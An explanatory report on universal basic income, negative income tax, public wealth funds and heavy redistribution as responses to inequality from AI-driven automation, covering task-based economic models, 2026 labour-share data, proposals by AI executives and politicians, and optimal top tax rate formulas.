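# Redistribution, universal basic income and decentralised welfare as responses to inequality from automation

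## What is being proposed, and by whom?

Most households of working age live mainly on wages. Much of the rest of national income goes to the owners of capital (land, buildings, machines, software, company shares), and far fewer people own much capital than can work. Automation, the transfer of tasks from people to machines, may shift more income to the owners of the machines and leave less for households that have only their labour to sell. Universal basic income, public ownership of capital and heavier taxes on the rich are responses to that possibility. The ideas are old, but AI has brought them back into politics. In 2026, the heads of three AI companies and members of two European governments talked publicly about incomes that do not depend on a job.

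### The terms

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every member of a society, with no work condition and no means test, which is a rule that limits a benefit to people whose income or wealth is below a set level. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), a charity that promotes UBI and publishes news about it, such as Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026), defines basic income as "a periodic cash payment unconditionally delivered to all on an individual basis". This definition contains five separate properties, and a good deal of confusion comes from schemes that have only some of them.

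*Universal* means that everyone gets the payment, including billionaires. Most of the experiments that newspapers call basic income are not universal. *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a count by the Stanford Basic Income Lab of 163 pilot programmes in the United States, 41 of them active. The people in them usually had low incomes, so what they received is better called a guaranteed income, meaning a regular unconditional cash payment to a selected group.

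*Unconditional* means that the recipient owes nothing in return, such as a job search, and needs no record of past contributions. Unemployment insurance does not meet this definition. The economist Ioana Marinescu pointed out to Rogelberg that it depends on earlier employment, which young people and the long-term jobless may not have.

*Individual* means one payment per person, whatever the household. A couple gets twice what a single person gets, although two people sharing a home do not pay twice the rent. An article in the Tax Journal, a British magazine for tax advisers, presents this as a drawback. *Regular* rules out a single lump sum, and *in cash* rules out food, housing or vouchers.

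BIEN's definition of a basic income doesn't specify an amount or which benefits the payment would replace. It covers both $50 a month on top of today's welfare state and $2,000 a month in place of it, so two people who support UBI may want nearly opposite policies. The Tax Journal defines UBI more narrowly, as a payment meant to replace most existing benefits and cover at least subsistence.

A negative income tax pays the most to people with no income, and the payment shrinks at a fixed rate as income rises. Universal basic capital gives everyone a share in productive assets and the income they yield, whereas a UBI gives only income. One way to provide universal basic capital is through a public wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of investments whose returns can pay for dividends or services.

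Any of these proposals could take the form of decentralised welfare, because the term describes who runs a scheme rather than what it pays. In a centralised system, the national government controls the funding, the rules and the delivery. Welfare is decentralised when local governments, communities or voluntary bodies control any of the three, so a benefit that a town council administers is decentralised even if the national treasury funds it.

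### How a basic income and a negative income tax can be the same thing

A UBI sounds extravagant and a negative income tax sounds thrifty, yet they can leave every person with exactly the same money.

If a government pays each adult $12,000 a year and taxes all other income at a flat 30%, someone who earns *y* dollars ends the year with 12,000 + 0.7*y*. If it instead guarantees $12,000 through a negative income tax and withdraws 30 cents of it for each dollar earned, the payment is 12,000 − 0.3*y*. Adding the person's earnings gives the same total, 12,000 + 0.7*y*.

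The payment falls to zero at earnings of $40,000, the break-even point. Under the same formula, a person who earns more pays in 30% of each dollar above $40,000.

| Earnings | UBI received | Tax at 30% | Negative income tax: net transfer | Final income, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | receives $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | receives $6,000 | $26,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | nothing | $40,000 |
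| $60,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 | pays $6,000 | $54,000 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | pays $18,000 | $82,000 |

For any guarantee *G* and rate *t*, the break-even point is *G*/*t*. An income tax with the right brackets can copy any withdrawal schedule, so a basic income can match a negative income tax even without a flat rate. But the two match only if they guarantee the same amount per person. If the negative income tax pays a couple less than two single people, as means-tested benefits commonly do, couples are worse off under it than under a basic income.

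In this example, the person on $100,000 receives $12,000 and pays $30,000, so the complaint that a UBI wastes money on the rich is wrong. The two designs differ in practical ways that can matter a lot to someone short of cash.

If a worker on $40,000 a year loses the job at the end of June and earns nothing more that year, annual earnings are $20,000 and the year's net gain is $6,000 under either scheme. The UBI pays $1,000 every month. The worker's tax cancels it out from January to June, and from July the worker has the full $1,000 a month to live on. If the authorities settle a negative income tax once a year, the worker receives the same $6,000 after the year has ended. They could pay it sooner only if they knew each month what everyone had earned.

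Edward Heath's Conservative government of 1970–74 planned to replace personal tax allowances with credits, which people who owed too little tax to use them would receive as cash. According to the Tax Journal, the plan failed when officials realised that PAYE, the system by which employers deduct income tax from wages, lacked the data, speed and flexibility to deliver benefits. British employers now report wages each time they pay them, so this is less of an obstacle. A universal basic income avoids most of the problem because the office paying it needs a list of residents and their bank accounts, but not their earnings.

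The two schemes also look different to the public. If the five people in the table were a whole country, the UBI would pay out $60,000 and collect $66,000, while the negative income tax would pay out $18,000 and collect $24,000. Both would leave the treasury with $6,000, but the UBI would appear in the budget as a programme more than three times the size, and opponents will quote that figure. On the other hand, a UBI marks nobody out as poor because everyone gets it, while a negative income tax sends money only to people below the break-even point.

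### Where the idea came from

Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797) is the usual starting point. Paine argued that the earth was originally common property, so landowners owe the rest of the community compensation for having enclosed it. He proposed a fund, financed by a tax on inheritances, that would give everyone, rich or poor, £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50, which today would be called a capital grant and a pension. His contemporary Thomas Spence proposed a decentralised scheme closer to a UBI, in which each parish would own its land, let it out, and divide the surplus rent equally among its inhabitants every quarter.

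In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman proposed a similar mechanism for very different reasons. His negative income tax was meant to replace existing welfare programmes and help the poor while interfering as little as possible with markets. In Friedman's illustration, a person could earn $600 before owing tax, and the government would make up half of any shortfall, so someone with no income would receive $300. By 1972 the idea had reached the left of American politics. George McGovern, the Democratic candidate for president that year, proposed a "demogrant" of $1,000 a year with advice from the economist James Tobin.

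The economist James Meade tied the idea to automation in 1964. In a passage quoted by the Tax Journal, he imagined highly profitable automated industries that needed few workers. Everyone else would have to take low-paid work serving the very rich, and society would return to an "immiserised proletariat of butlers, footmen, kitchen maids and other hangers-on". His concern was low pay rather than the mass unemployment that dominates the current discussion. His remedy, in a phrase of 1975, was a weekly "social dividend" for every citizen. By 1984 he was writing of machines with "intelligent or semi-intelligent powers" of handling data, which would make equipment a close substitute for labour.

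The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued that a basic income should have no work condition. "Why Surfers Should Be Fed" (1991) compares two characters: Crazy, who wants a high income and works hard for it, and Lazy, who would rather take it easy. Van Parijs held that a state that is neutral between ways of life has no grounds for favouring Crazy's tastes. He added that jobs are scarce and a good job is partly a valuable asset that its holder happened to get, so Lazy may claim some compensation for leaving it to others. The Tax Journal reports the objection that this argument does not clearly distinguish chosen leisure from the idleness that sickness, disability or unemployment forces on people.

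### Who proposes what in 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the most detailed and most conditional statement of the three company heads. Amodei's essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, appeared on 10 June 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). It proposes that governments first measure job displacement properly, then offer incentives to slow it, such as wage insurance for people who have to take a worse-paid job and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. Amodei expects long-term income support to become necessary only if the loss of work is large and the demand for labour falls permanently. This support could take the form of "universal capital accounts" or a UBI funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax (the tax on profits from selling assets).

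Amodei reasons that AI may loosen the trade-off between growth and equality. Governments have hesitated to tax heavily because growth is fragile. If AI makes growth fast and robust, he argues, the hard part becomes sharing the proceeds. He does not specify the size of the payment or the threshold for the condition, and he speaks of support for "a significant fraction of the labor force" rather than everyone. Anthropic also announced a $200 million commitment, but Fortune (2026) found few details about it on the day of the announcement.

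Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has moved away from cash payments. He helped finance a set of experiments with them that began in 2020. In 2024 he floated "universal basic compute" on the All-In podcast. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* reported that everyone would get a share of a future model's computing capacity, to use, resell or give away. This would be universal but not in cash, and its value to a household would rise and fall with the market price of computing. Altman later told The Atlantic's chief executive that he believed in UBI less than he once had, in an interview that Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates to 30 April 2026. He said a fixed payment could be useful but would not be enough. Weeks quotes his alternative in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your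 safety net*, "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund that same month.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and xAI, promises a more generous "universal high income" but explains it in less detail. He was already using the phrase in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, which Fortune (2023) covered that November. On 17 April 2026 he posted on X that federal cheques for such an income were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. In the same post, which International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that there would be no inflation, because AI and robots would increase output by far more than the money supply grew.

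The arithmetic is sound. If output grows faster than money, and money changes hands at the same speed as before, average prices fall. But the argument depends on the extra output existing by the time people spend the cheques. Even if average prices fall, things that robots cannot make more of, such as land in a popular city, may not get cheaper. Musk did not say how large the income would be.

According to Knight, people who stand to gain so much from AI propose to share the gains because they need customers and political stability. Weeks is more suspicious and warns that private schemes for sharing computing power could make citizens dependent on companies, whereas legislation and progressive taxes would not. Marinescu doubts that the goodwill will last, because once the winners know who they are, they may ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. This possibility is an argument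 for settling the taxes early.

The politicians have committed to less than the headlines about them suggest. In the last week of January 2026, Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, told the Financial Times that the country would have to think carefully about how to "soft-land" industries that disappear, with "some sort of UBI" and lifelong retraining. Rogelberg's report describes this as the government weighing UBI. Stockwood had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it.

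In Germany, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger of the centre-right CDU, said in March 2026 that a basic income could be part of the answer to AI's effects on jobs. According to osna.fm, he added that people need purposeful activity and would go mad watching videos at home. By 13 October he had dropped the term "unconditional basic income" as too loaded, but he still wanted to examine the concept. Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* also reports that he called for a tax on AI revenue to pay for retraining and rebuilding the labour market, not for a basic income.

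Chancellor Friedrich Merz was asked about basic income at a press conference on 2 November. He said that it has many drawbacks, and that AI will change work so fundamentally that Germans will have to think about many such matters in the coming years. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) saw a hint of sympathy in his answer, since the CDU would be expected to reject the idea outright.

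The German forecast does not meet Amodei's condition for income support, which is proof that job losses are permanent. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, cites the head of the Federal Employment Agency, Andrea Nahles, who expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. That would be a painful reshuffle, but demand for labour would not fall permanently. Whether this justifies a basic income depends on the purpose of the payment. If it compensates people for lost jobs, retraining and unemployment benefit may be enough. Mureithi would rather treat it as everyone's share of what AI produces, which would be due whether or not jobs disappear. Kirsten Herrmann of the German campaign group Mein Grundeinkommen wants it in place before any crisis in the labour market, whereas the proof Amodei would wait for could take years to arrive.

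## How does automation raise inequality?

Automation can widen inequality long before the demand for labour falls permanently. It can hold down the pay of some workers while others do well. It can also shift a share of total income from workers to owners, even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut.

### Tasks, machines and wages

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a collection of tasks rather than jobs. An insurance office, for instance, has to type in claims, check them, calm angry customers and decide what to pay. The firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply.

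Automating a task first displaces workers. An insurance office that automates claims entry needs fewer clerks, and wages make up a smaller part of its costs. But if it passes some of the saving on in lower premiums, customers buy more insurance or spend the money on other things, and the businesses they buy from need people for work that machines still cannot do. The size of this productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and the machine costs $5, the saving is big enough to create work elsewhere. If the machine costs $29, the clerk still loses the job but hardly anyone gains, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation.

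People also invent new tasks, some of which suit people better than machines. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls this the reinstatement effect. It always raises the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive for their work. The productivity effect can raise wages, but it does not return lost tasks to workers.

In the simplest version of the model, every task takes an equal slice of spending, so the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people do. With a fixed number of workers,

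average wage = labour share × output per worker.

If people do 60 of 100 tasks and machines take over six of them, the labour share falls from 60% to 54%. Wages then fall unless output per worker rises by more than 11%. If six new tasks done by people replace six done by machines, the share returns to 60%.

For much of the twentieth century, workers' losses and gains from automation roughly balanced. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that demand for American labour grew more slowly in the three decades before 2019 because automation displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks for people appeared more slowly and productivity grew less.

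The productivity effect also depends on customers having money to spend. Workers spend more of their income than owners do, so layoffs reduce businesses' sales, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why each firm may ignore this. In its illustrative example, a worker costs $100 and the replacement AI costs $30, so the firm saves $70. The worker replaces $30 of the lost wage with other income and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. If ten firms share the market equally, only $3.50 of that loss falls on the firm that made the layoff. Each firm therefore automates more than the ten would choose together, and owners lose as well as workers. The basic model assumes that owners buy none of the industry's products. The problem remains when this assumption is relaxed, but owners usually invest the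 profits they don't spend, and investments such as building data centres also employ workers. The model fits a single industry better than a whole economy.

Automation widens pay gaps because it displaces some groups of workers more than others. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the American workforce into 500 groups by characteristics such as sex, age and education, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over. Groups that did routine work in fast-automating industries fell behind the rest in pay. This displacement accounts for 50–70% of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016, even after allowing for weaker unions and companies' growing market power. One of their measures of automation is based on the fall in an industry's labour share, which can have other causes, but a measure based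 on robots, machinery and software gave similar results.

AI may not raise inequality in the same way as earlier automation. Earlier machines replaced assembly workers and clerks, while AI can do much of what lawyers, analysts and programmers do. If robots that can do manual work are scarce, manual workers could fare better than office workers for a while. The income gap between plumbers and accountants might then narrow, even as both fall further behind people who own shares.

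### Who owns the machines

Since few people own much capital, a falling labour share raises inequality. Suppose ten people each earn a wage of $60,000, and one of them also owns all the capital, which brings in $400,000. Total income is $1 million, the labour share is 60%, and the owner gets 46% of the total. Automation then doubles total income and cuts the labour share to 40%. Everyone's wage rises to $80,000, but the owner's income rises to $1.28 million, 64% of the total. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 (all incomes equal) to 1 (one person has everything), rises from 0.36 to 0.54.

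Real ownership is less lopsided, but still very unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by its own estimate, over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares held by households, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. The coefficient would be 0.9 even if everyone within each of these groups held the same amount, and holdings within the top 1% are surely very unequal.

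Wages are unequal too, and more so if people who earn nothing are included. With them included, the Gini coefficient for wages in rich countries is about 0.55 to 0.6, and income from capital is much more concentrated, according to the Stone Center (2025), an inequality research centre in New York.

If everyone held the same mix of assets, the American income Gini would rise towards 0.75 as labour's share of income fell to zero. The highest Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the American figure to exceed 0.75, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, and inexpensive homes do not help produce or run robots. The gains would go to company owners, and many of the most promising companies do not sell shares to the public. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

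Ownership could also keep getting more concentrated, since the rich save more of their income and can earn higher returns. In the past this partly corrected itself, because having more machines per worker made each worker more valuable and each machine less so, which raised wages and lowered the return on capital. If machines no longer need workers, this correction stops. Poor countries would also lose a way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average by importing equipment and putting underused labour to work with it, which works only while that labour is valuable.

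In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) complained of losing track of the separate questions in the essay, such as how easily machines replace workers and how much returns differ between investors. These questions do need separating, because unequal returns, which concentrate capital, matter far less to most people's incomes if labour keeps more than half of national income.

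### When labour's share recovers and when it disappears

Whether labour keeps its share depends on whether AI works with people or instead of them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, express this in a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs:

$$Y = F(K, G(H, AI))$$

*Y* is output and *K* is physical capital, including computer chips and robots as well as buildings. *H* is human cognitive work and *AI* is software. The function *G* combines people's work and AI's into *S*, the instructions that tell the physical capital what to do. The example they give is

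$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\theta} + (1-\alpha) S^{\theta}\right)^{1/\theta}, \qquad S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta) AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

where α and β are weights between 0 and 1. θ is always negative, which means that hardware and instructions need each other: more robots are of little use without something to direct them. The scenarios differ in ω. When it is negative, people and AI need each other in the same way. When it lies between 0 and 1, AI can do the work without people.

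If each input earns roughly what it contributes, the formula implies that

$$\frac{\text{labour's income}}{\text{AI's income}} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{H}{AI}\right)^{\omega}$$

Suppose β is one half and the economy starts with equal amounts of human work and AI, so workers and AI's owners earn the same. If the amount of AI then grows a hundredfold, workers earn 100 times as much as AI's owners when ω is −1, but a tenth as much when ω is 0.5.

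The owners of something very useful could still end up with little if it becomes abundant. Trammell and Patel compare them to people who own the oases in a desert. An owner who digs another well earns more. But if all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls, and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks it.

If AI remains a tool, it makes people more productive, and its owners do well at first. But the supply of human work soon limits output, while AI keeps getting cheaper. AI's share of income shrinks towards zero, and labour ends up with all the income that does not go to physical capital.

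Under partial automation, the labour share also recovers, but it takes longer. AI does some of the essential tasks by itself, and people move into the others. As the automated tasks become cheap, a growing part of spending goes on those that still need people. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Haircuts, for example, have become more expensive relative to shirts because barbers have not speeded up nearly as much as textile mills. Output rises much further than it does when AI is only a tool, but inequality may stay high for longer.

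Transformative AI can do every economically valuable task better than people, so displaced workers have no other tasks to move to. Human work becomes a negligible part of *S*. Owners of AI software can run more copies wherever there is hardware, so hardware becomes the bottleneck. The share of income going to physical capital then tends to 100%, and the shares going to labour and AI software tend to zero. AI companies might still take a very large share until chips and robots run short. In the long run, the distribution of income depends only on who owns the physical capital and how heavily governments tax it, which is why Growiec and colleagues favour capital taxes and wider ownership.

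Wages need not fall to near zero even if the labour share does. If output grows tenfold while the labour share drops from 55% to 11%, total pay doubles. The model also does not predict when any of this will happen. It assumes that ω turns positive once AI can do everything, so the collapse of the labour share follows almost directly from the definition of transformative AI. Whether such AI will arrive and spread through the economy remains uncertain.

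Past evidence suggests that ω is negative. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the United States. Growiec and colleagues cite a similar finding for software and human cognitive work in recent decades. But those studies covered machines that needed people to run them, so they are weak evidence about machines that can run without people.

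### What has happened so far

Labour received 52.8% of the output of US nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the smallest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

The labour share fell mainly because pay did not keep up with prices. The share is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. In the slightly broader business sector, which includes farms, unit labour costs rose at an annual rate of 1.2% in that quarter while output prices rose at 7.4%. Corporate profits per unit of output (outside finance) rose 17.8% over the year. AI may have contributed to those profits, but the data do not look like machines replacing hours of work. Hours rose a little, and productivity, or output per hour, had grown 2.2% in nonfarm businesses over the previous year, close to its average of 2.1%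 since 1947.

The third-quarter figures were slightly more consistent with automation. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% and unit labour costs fell by 0.7%. One quarter is weak evidence, though, because productivity growth in the business sector had swung from 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.6% at the start of 2026.

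A broader measure, from the Commerce Department, put employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. The Commerce Department's measure covers the whole economy but excludes what the self-employed earn from their own work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates those earnings and includes them in its 52.8% figure, so the gap between the two figures is not a fall from one quarter to the next.

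Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a jobs website, sees signs of a structural shift in which businesses produce more from roughly the same hours. It lists early effects of AI as one possible cause, along with efficiency gains and better use of existing staff. It had earlier reported that the labour share fell to a record low of 54.1% in the first quarter, according to preliminary figures.

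In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that more than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, with AI cited as a primary driver in more than half the cases. The share was much smaller across all industries, where employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of some 1.2 million job cuts announced in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks them.

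Employers' explanations for job cuts are weak evidence of whether AI is replacing workers. Shareholders would rather hear about AI than about falling sales or excessive hiring during the pandemic, and for a company that sells AI, the claim is also advertising. Some firms cut staff to free up money for AI rather than because AI can do the employees' work. Even an honest manager cannot know how many jobs would have been cut without AI. Announcements can also understate the effect, because firms can stop recruiting graduates without announcing it.

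*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that since generative AI began to spread in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The study controls for firm-wide shocks, but higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom hit software at about the same time and may have hurt beginners most. If AI is the cause, the harm could last beyond the first missed job, because people learn in junior jobs to do the work that AI cannot yet do.

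### Why human work may stay valuable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adapt to AI slowly too, and many jobs to shift towards directing and checking it.

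Growiec and colleagues accept part of this. They call AI's economic effects disappointing so far outside a few uses such as coding, and blame slow adoption, the cost of reorganising firms and a dip in productivity that often comes before the gains. The studies they cite as evidence of these disappointing effects date from 2025, which is old for this field.

Slow adoption would give governments time to prepare, but the labour share would still fall eventually. A lasting bottleneck, where an essential part of the work can't be automated, would prevent that fall. The people who can do that part would become more valuable as the rest of the work got cheaper, and the labour share could even rise. Growiec and colleagues expect pay to rise for workers whose jobs contain such tasks, while people whose whole job AI can do would earn no more than it costs to run the AI. Inequality between workers could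 therefore grow even if labour as a whole kept its share of income.

Trammell and Patel doubt that bottlenecks will last. The more a bottleneck raises wages, the more profitable it becomes to build a machine that removes it. If such a machine is possible at any price, wages will eventually rise far enough to make it worth building. Some work may be safe because customers want a person to do it, as with athletes and musicians. But this work would sustain labour's share of the whole economy only if people spent a rapidly growing part of their income on it as machine-made alternatives became plentiful.

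## Why redistribute heavily, and why not?

Governments already move a good deal of income from rich to poor. Heavy redistribution would take much more from the people who gain most from automation, for instance through top tax rates above 70%, and spend it on everyone else. Most of the arguments for and against it are the same whether the money goes out as a basic income, a share in a fund or free services.

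### What an extra dollar is worth

An extra dollar does more good for a poorer person than for a richer one. Economists often model this by assuming that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that going from $20,000 to $40,000 helps a person as much as going from $2 million to $4 million. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to income. *The Case for a Progressive Tax* (Diamond and Saez, 2011) applies this to the United States in 2007, when the richest 1% had an average income of $1,364,000 and the median family had $52,700. On this assumption, an extra dollar was worth 3.9% as much to someone with that average income as to the median family.

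Taken alone, the argument justifies too much redistribution. It would support moving a dollar from the top 1% to a median family even if 96 cents were lost on the way, and a government that followed it would level all incomes. The argument requires only a rough comparison of people's wellbeing, though some critics deny that any such comparison is possible. Few people doubt that losing $1,000 hurts a family behind on its rent more than it hurts a millionaire, but people disagree about how much income the transfer would destroy.

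### How high a top tax rate can go

People may work, save or invest less if they keep less of what they earn, which leaves less to share. This is the trade-off between equity and efficiency. For the highest earners, Diamond and Saez simplify it by looking for the tax rate that raises the most money from them. This ignores the harm to the taxpayers themselves, which is nearly right if a dollar in their hands counts for so little. The rate is

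$$\tau^* = \frac{1}{1 + a \cdot e}$$

Here τ* is the share of each extra dollar above some high threshold that goes to taxes. *a* is the average income of people above the threshold, divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the threshold, and it measures how thin the top of the income distribution is. The American top 1% started at about $400,000 and averaged about $1.2 million, so *a* was 1.2/(1.2 − 0.4) = 1.5. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which top earners' reported income rises when the share they keep of an extra dollar rises by 1%. Diamond and Saez use a mid-range estimate of 0.25, which gives τ* = 1/(1 + 1.5 × 0.25), or about 73%.

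To see why revenue peaks at 73%, suppose the government raises the rate from there by one percentage point. The average top earner has $800,000 above the threshold and would owe $8,000 more if nothing else changed. But at 73% people keep only 27 cents of an extra dollar, so losing another cent cuts what they keep by 3.7%. They then report about 0.9% less income, or $11,000, and the treasury loses 73% of that, or $8,000, which cancels the gain. At 42.5%, the top rate when Diamond and Saez wrote, the same increase would lose only about $2,200, for a net gain of $5,800.

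Both percentages combine federal and state income tax with Medicare and sales taxes. Alan Reynolds of the Cato Institute fairly stresses that the 73% is not a federal income tax rate, and that the rate that raises the most revenue need not be the best one for the economy. Just below that rate, a tax increase that takes $8,000 from a top earner brings the treasury almost nothing, so it makes sense only if the top earner's loss hardly counts. Diamond and Saez show how much that loss would have to count to change the best rate. If a top earner's dollar is worth 4% of a dollar of public money, the best rate drops by about one point. To justify 42.5% at the same elasticity, a top earner's dollar would have to be worth 72% of a dollar of public money.

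Much more depends on *e*. If it were 0.9, the existing 42.5% would already raise the most revenue. An often-cited study by Jonathan Gruber and Saez put it at 0.57 for the taxable income of top earners, which implies a revenue-maximising rate of 54%, but at only 0.17 for their income before deductions, which implies 80%. Much of the response may therefore be a change in what people deduct, which a government can reduce by closing loopholes. Some of it is also a change in when people take their income. In 1992 American executives cashed in stock options before a tax rise the following year, which moved income between years without showing that anyone worked less.

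The best rate is higher still if some top incomes are rents, meaning pay beyond what it takes to get the work done. An executive who keeps most of each extra dollar has good reason to bargain hard with the board, and whatever the executive wins comes out of someone else's income. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2014), in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, therefore split *e* into responses through work, tax avoidance and bargaining. If nobody avoids tax, and *b* is the part of *e* that comes from bargaining, the formula becomes

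$$\tau^* = \frac{1 + a \cdot b}{1 + a \cdot e}$$

With *a* = 1.5 and *e* = 0.25 as before, the best rate rises from 73% to about 84% if bargaining accounts for 0.10 of the 0.25. If the whole response were bargaining, the best rate would be 100%, because the tax would not shrink the economy.

Piketty and his co-authors found that cuts in top tax rates went with a larger share of income for the top 1% but not with faster growth. In an earlier version of their work, they also found that chief executives' pay is lower in countries with high top rates, even among companies with similar performance, and that the link is strongest in badly governed firms. These findings fit the bargaining explanation but don't prove it, since governments that cut top taxes in the 1980s often weakened unions and deregulated finance too.

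Automation could raise the tax rate that the formula gives, because *a* falls as income becomes more concentrated at the very top. If *a* were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the rate would rise from 73% to 77%. But the formula covers income that people report each year, and the owners of AI companies mostly get rich through shares that they don't have to sell. Diamond and Saez would also tax income from capital, partly because the rich can often disguise pay as a return on investment.

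### Investment and new ideas

The elasticity measures the fall in top earners' own income, but not what everyone else loses when an invention is never made. The Stanford economist Charles Jones includes this wider loss in a model where new ideas drive growth and successful ones are rewarded with very high incomes. Inventors capture only part of what their ideas are worth, so discouraging them makes the whole country poorer. Suppose a higher top rate raises 1% of national income for the poor but slows innovation until everyone's income is 2% lower than it would otherwise be. A household that received money only in proportion to its income would be worse off, although a poor household that received much more might still gain. Jones finds that the effect on innovation greatly lowers the best top tax rate. Governments could subsidise research instead, but grant committees would not have known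 to fund Walmart's business methods or the idea of Uber.

The countries with the biggest tax cuts did not grow faster, but this is weaker evidence against Jones's argument than it seems, because ideas cross borders. If lower American taxes led to a better search engine, French productivity would rise too, so comparing growth in the two countries would not show the effect of the tax cut. Jones's argument also challenges Amodei's view that fast growth from AI will leave room for redistribution. If that growth depends on investors expecting a large return, a heavy tax on the return could slow it.

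In *Laffer Curves Are Flat*, Moore, Pecoraro and Splinter (2026) modelled how American business owners shift income between different kinds of company and how one tax affects another. They found that the revenue-maximising rate is lower than earlier studies had estimated, and that moving towards it would raise little extra revenue. City Journal, which describes the three as economists at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, notes that cutting the top rate wouldn't raise money either.

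Berger, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Labor Market Power with Worker and Firm Heterogeneity*, argue that steeply progressive taxes let employers pay workers further below what they produce, because workers keep less of the raise that comes with a better job and are less likely to move. They still find progressive taxes worthwhile, but allowing for this effect reduces the best degree of progressivity by a third and the benefit from it by two-thirds.

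Heavy taxes can also drive capital abroad. If a country taxes AI profits far more heavily than its neighbours, companies may build their next data centres across the border, and they can shift profits on paper without moving anything. World Commerce Review's *Future tax challenges in an AI-driven economy* accepts that a rising capital share justifies higher capital taxes, but advises countries to keep taxes on profits from becoming high by international standards. The best evidence on the other side comes from Gravelle (2026), who reviewed the research in *Corporate Taxation* for the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. She concludes that the corporate tax rate that raises the most revenue is high, and that increases would bring in nearly as much as they would if companies didn't react. Small countries have less room to raise taxes than the United States, whose customers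 and engineers are hard for a company to give up. Her conclusion is also about revenue, and a tax can raise plenty of money while still deterring some investment.

### Insurance that nobody sells

Taxing people who gain from automation to support those who lose from it works roughly like insurance against losing a career. Someone who starts training as an accountant at 20 cannot know whether the job will still exist when they are 45, but private insurers don't offer policies that replace decades of lost wages, for two reasons. Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn down in the same year, whereas automation could eliminate jobs across a whole occupation at once. The people keenest to buy such a policy would also be those who already suspected that their jobs were going.

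Redistribution can be worth a lot even to people who expect to do well. Suppose a young worker has an even chance of earning $180,000 or $20,000 a year, an average of $100,000. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, this gamble is worth the same to the worker as a guaranteed $60,000. A scheme that evened out the two outcomes would therefore leave the worker better off even if it wasted a third of the money, since they would still get about $67,000.

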